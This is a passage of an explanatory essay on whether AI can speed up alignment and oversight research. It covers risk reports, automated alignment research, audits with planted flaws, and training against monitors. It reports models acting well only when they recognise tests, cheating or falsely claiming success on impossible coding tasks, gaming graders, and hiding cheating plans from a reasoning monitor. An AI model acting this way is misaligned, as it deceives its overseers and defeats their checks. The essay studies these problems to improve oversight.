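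Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised someone was testing them. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could still do harm in real use. Both explanations predict a low rate of bad behaviour in the test, so repeating the test can't settle the question.

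Companies still have to make a judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Misalignment means that a model has aims its developers did not intend. The company gives four reasons:

- its experience with earlier models;
- its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial;
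- an examination of how it trained the models in question;
- its tests of those models' behaviour.

It also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Reassurance based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve.

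Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although it made no redactions to their review. Someone with more access might have been more reassured, or less. METR can give a numerical estimate and a range for how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but only a best guess about misalignment.

### The case for a widening gap

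Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make the most detailed argument that AI will help less with alignment, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to judge whether the next is safe, and they assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

Some tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging the results. One such task is deciding what a test on a small model shows about a much stronger one. Capability research involves judgement too, but its researchers can usually train the model and measure whether it improved. Alignment researchers may discover their mistake only after a company has released a dangerous model.

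Bowkis and colleagues also argue that reviewers will find AI's mistakes harder to catch than people's. If training rewards work that human judges approve of, the mistakes that remain will be the ones human judges miss. Nobody has measured the real error rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 of 100 human-written papers contain a serious error and reviewers catch 16 of them. They accept the other 84 papers, and 4 of those, or about 5%, are wrong. Now suppose only 10 of 100 AI-written papers contain a serious error, but reviewers catch just 2 of them. They accept the other 98 papers, and 8 of those, or about 8%, are wrong. The accepted research is less reliable even though the AI makes half as many serious errors.

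AI agents already sometimes overstate their work when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose, using the same invented figures as for a failed attack on a code, that a model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw and that each of the four lines of evidence in Anthropic's report would miss it half the time. If the four fail independently and none finds anything, the chance of a flaw drops to 0.7%. If all four would miss it for the same reason, such as the model recognising tests, they count as one piece of evidence and the chance drops only to 5.3%. The true figure probably lies somewhere between. Having many copies of one model do the work makes this problem worse, because the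 copies have the same training and probably the same blind spots.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more hopeful. His April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates research that experiments can test from conceptual research, where people must judge the arguments themselves. He expects conceptual research to be harder to evaluate, but suggests that AI could speed up the experimental work first, which might then make it safer to trust AI with the conceptual work.

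Chen and colleagues share part of the worry, even though their own agents did well. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. More serious faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each test would take far longer. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Two replies

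Capability research also needs good judgement and expensive experiments. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had trouble choosing what to investigate, and those in Epoch AI's experiment could not match one good human idea. Formal review of AI research isn't very dependable either. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

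That narrows the gap between the two kinds of research but doesn't remove it. A company doesn't need the conference to find out whether a training method works, because it can use the method and see. METR's estimate also suggests that Anthropic's models are already improving twice as fast despite AI's poor judgement. Epoch AI has found similar accelerations in capability mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

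The other reply is that oversight benefits from general ability. A stronger model can read more code, run more experiments and monitor more of what other models do. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is a small example. In mathematics, skill learned on problems with known answers has in some cases carried over to problems without them. If the same happened with judgements about AI systems, oversight could improve quickly without any new instrument.

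If AI sped up oversight research, people would still need a way to tell that it had, as they could in mathematics by checking the new proofs. Better models also make oversight harder, because they produce more complicated work and may be better at recognising tests. Oversight research could therefore speed up a lot and still fall behind capabilities research.

Jones's model of research tasks gives a rough idea of how large the gap could be. Suppose machines do 80% of the tasks in capability research but only 50% in oversight research, at a hundredth of the human cost, with strict bottlenecks. Capability research then goes 4.8 times as fast as it would without machines, and oversight research twice as fast. To keep the previous balance, companies would have to raise the ratio of oversight spending to capability spending 2.4-fold. The shares are guesses, but the example shows that a company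 can offset part of the imbalance with money if it can find enough people for the tasks that machines can't do.

Oversight research is more likely to fall further behind capability research than to catch up on questions where there is no way to score the answers, such as whether a model would deceive people when it matters. AI may well help oversight keep up on known faults that have good benchmarks.

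### Building instruments on purpose

If oversight lacks good checks, one remedy is to build them sooner. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general version of this idea called "differential technological development". He argued that people should try to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, since the order in which technologies arrive can affect how much harm they do. This doesn't require halting progress altogether.

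In AI, the same work often helps both oversight and capability. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it then helped turn language models into popular products. A tool that could reliably grade open-ended research would greatly help oversight, but companies could also use its grades to train more capable models. A tool that only detects deception would do less for capability. Anyone funding instruments for safety should therefore ask who else would use them, as well as how accurate they are.

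Krauss suggests building instruments deliberately across all of science. He proposes methods laboratories, whose main job would be to invent research tools, and a table of existing methods to reveal combinations that nobody has tried. He offers only an outline, with no trial showing that such laboratories work. His own history gives some reason for doubt, since the inventors of the ten most productive tools were mostly working researchers who had run into the limits of an older tool. A laboratory for oversight tools would probably do best if its staff also audited real models.

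The most practical instrument so far is a test with planted flaws. In March 2025, Anthropic described a model that its researchers had secretly trained to do whatever raised its score from the systems that grade AI answers, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams tried to find the flaw without being told what it was, and three succeeded. That July, the company reported that an AI agent working alone found the flaw 13% of the time, and 42% when another agent combined the results of many investigations. Because the researchers knew the answer, they could measure how good the auditors were and whether a new technique helped.

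A trustworthy measurement requires many planted flaws. An auditor would need to find 59 out of 59 to give 95% confidence that the audit catches at least 95% of flaws. Even then, the result applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Weber's critics faced the same problem when they calibrated his detector. Test-makers can reduce this problem by having different groups plant flaws in different ways, without telling the auditors what kinds to expect.

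Bowkis and colleagues would apply the same approach to research itself. One group would have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. They also suggest giving non-experts problems that experts can already judge, to see whether AI helps the non-experts reach the right answer. Researchers could also use finished studies that appeared after a model's training data ends, as CASP uses protein structures that nobody has published yet. All of these tests let researchers check judgements against known answers, which they otherwise couldn't do.

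Developers may also be tempted to train against a good test. In March 2025, OpenAI reported an experiment in which a second model read a first model's written reasoning and penalised it for planning to cheat. After enough of this training, the first model still cheated but stopped writing down its plans, which made its reasoning less useful for detecting cheating. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, described training that cut one model's rate of secretly breaking rules from 13% to 0.4%. The model also became more likely to say it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness accounted for some of the improvement.

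The best protection is to keep some tests out of training. Chen and colleagues kept the data for their hidden benchmark where the agents couldn't reach it. In their experiments with larger models and with Opus 4.8, they also rejected any method that made a model more likely to recognise a test.

A hidden test becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between models, even if they never train on it. If they try 50 versions of a model and release the one that scores best, its score will overstate how good it is, because they selected it for passing that test. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which methods to study further, so they relied on Petri for the final check. Oversight researchers will therefore need a steady supply of new tests, and some should come from people who don't work for the company that made the model.
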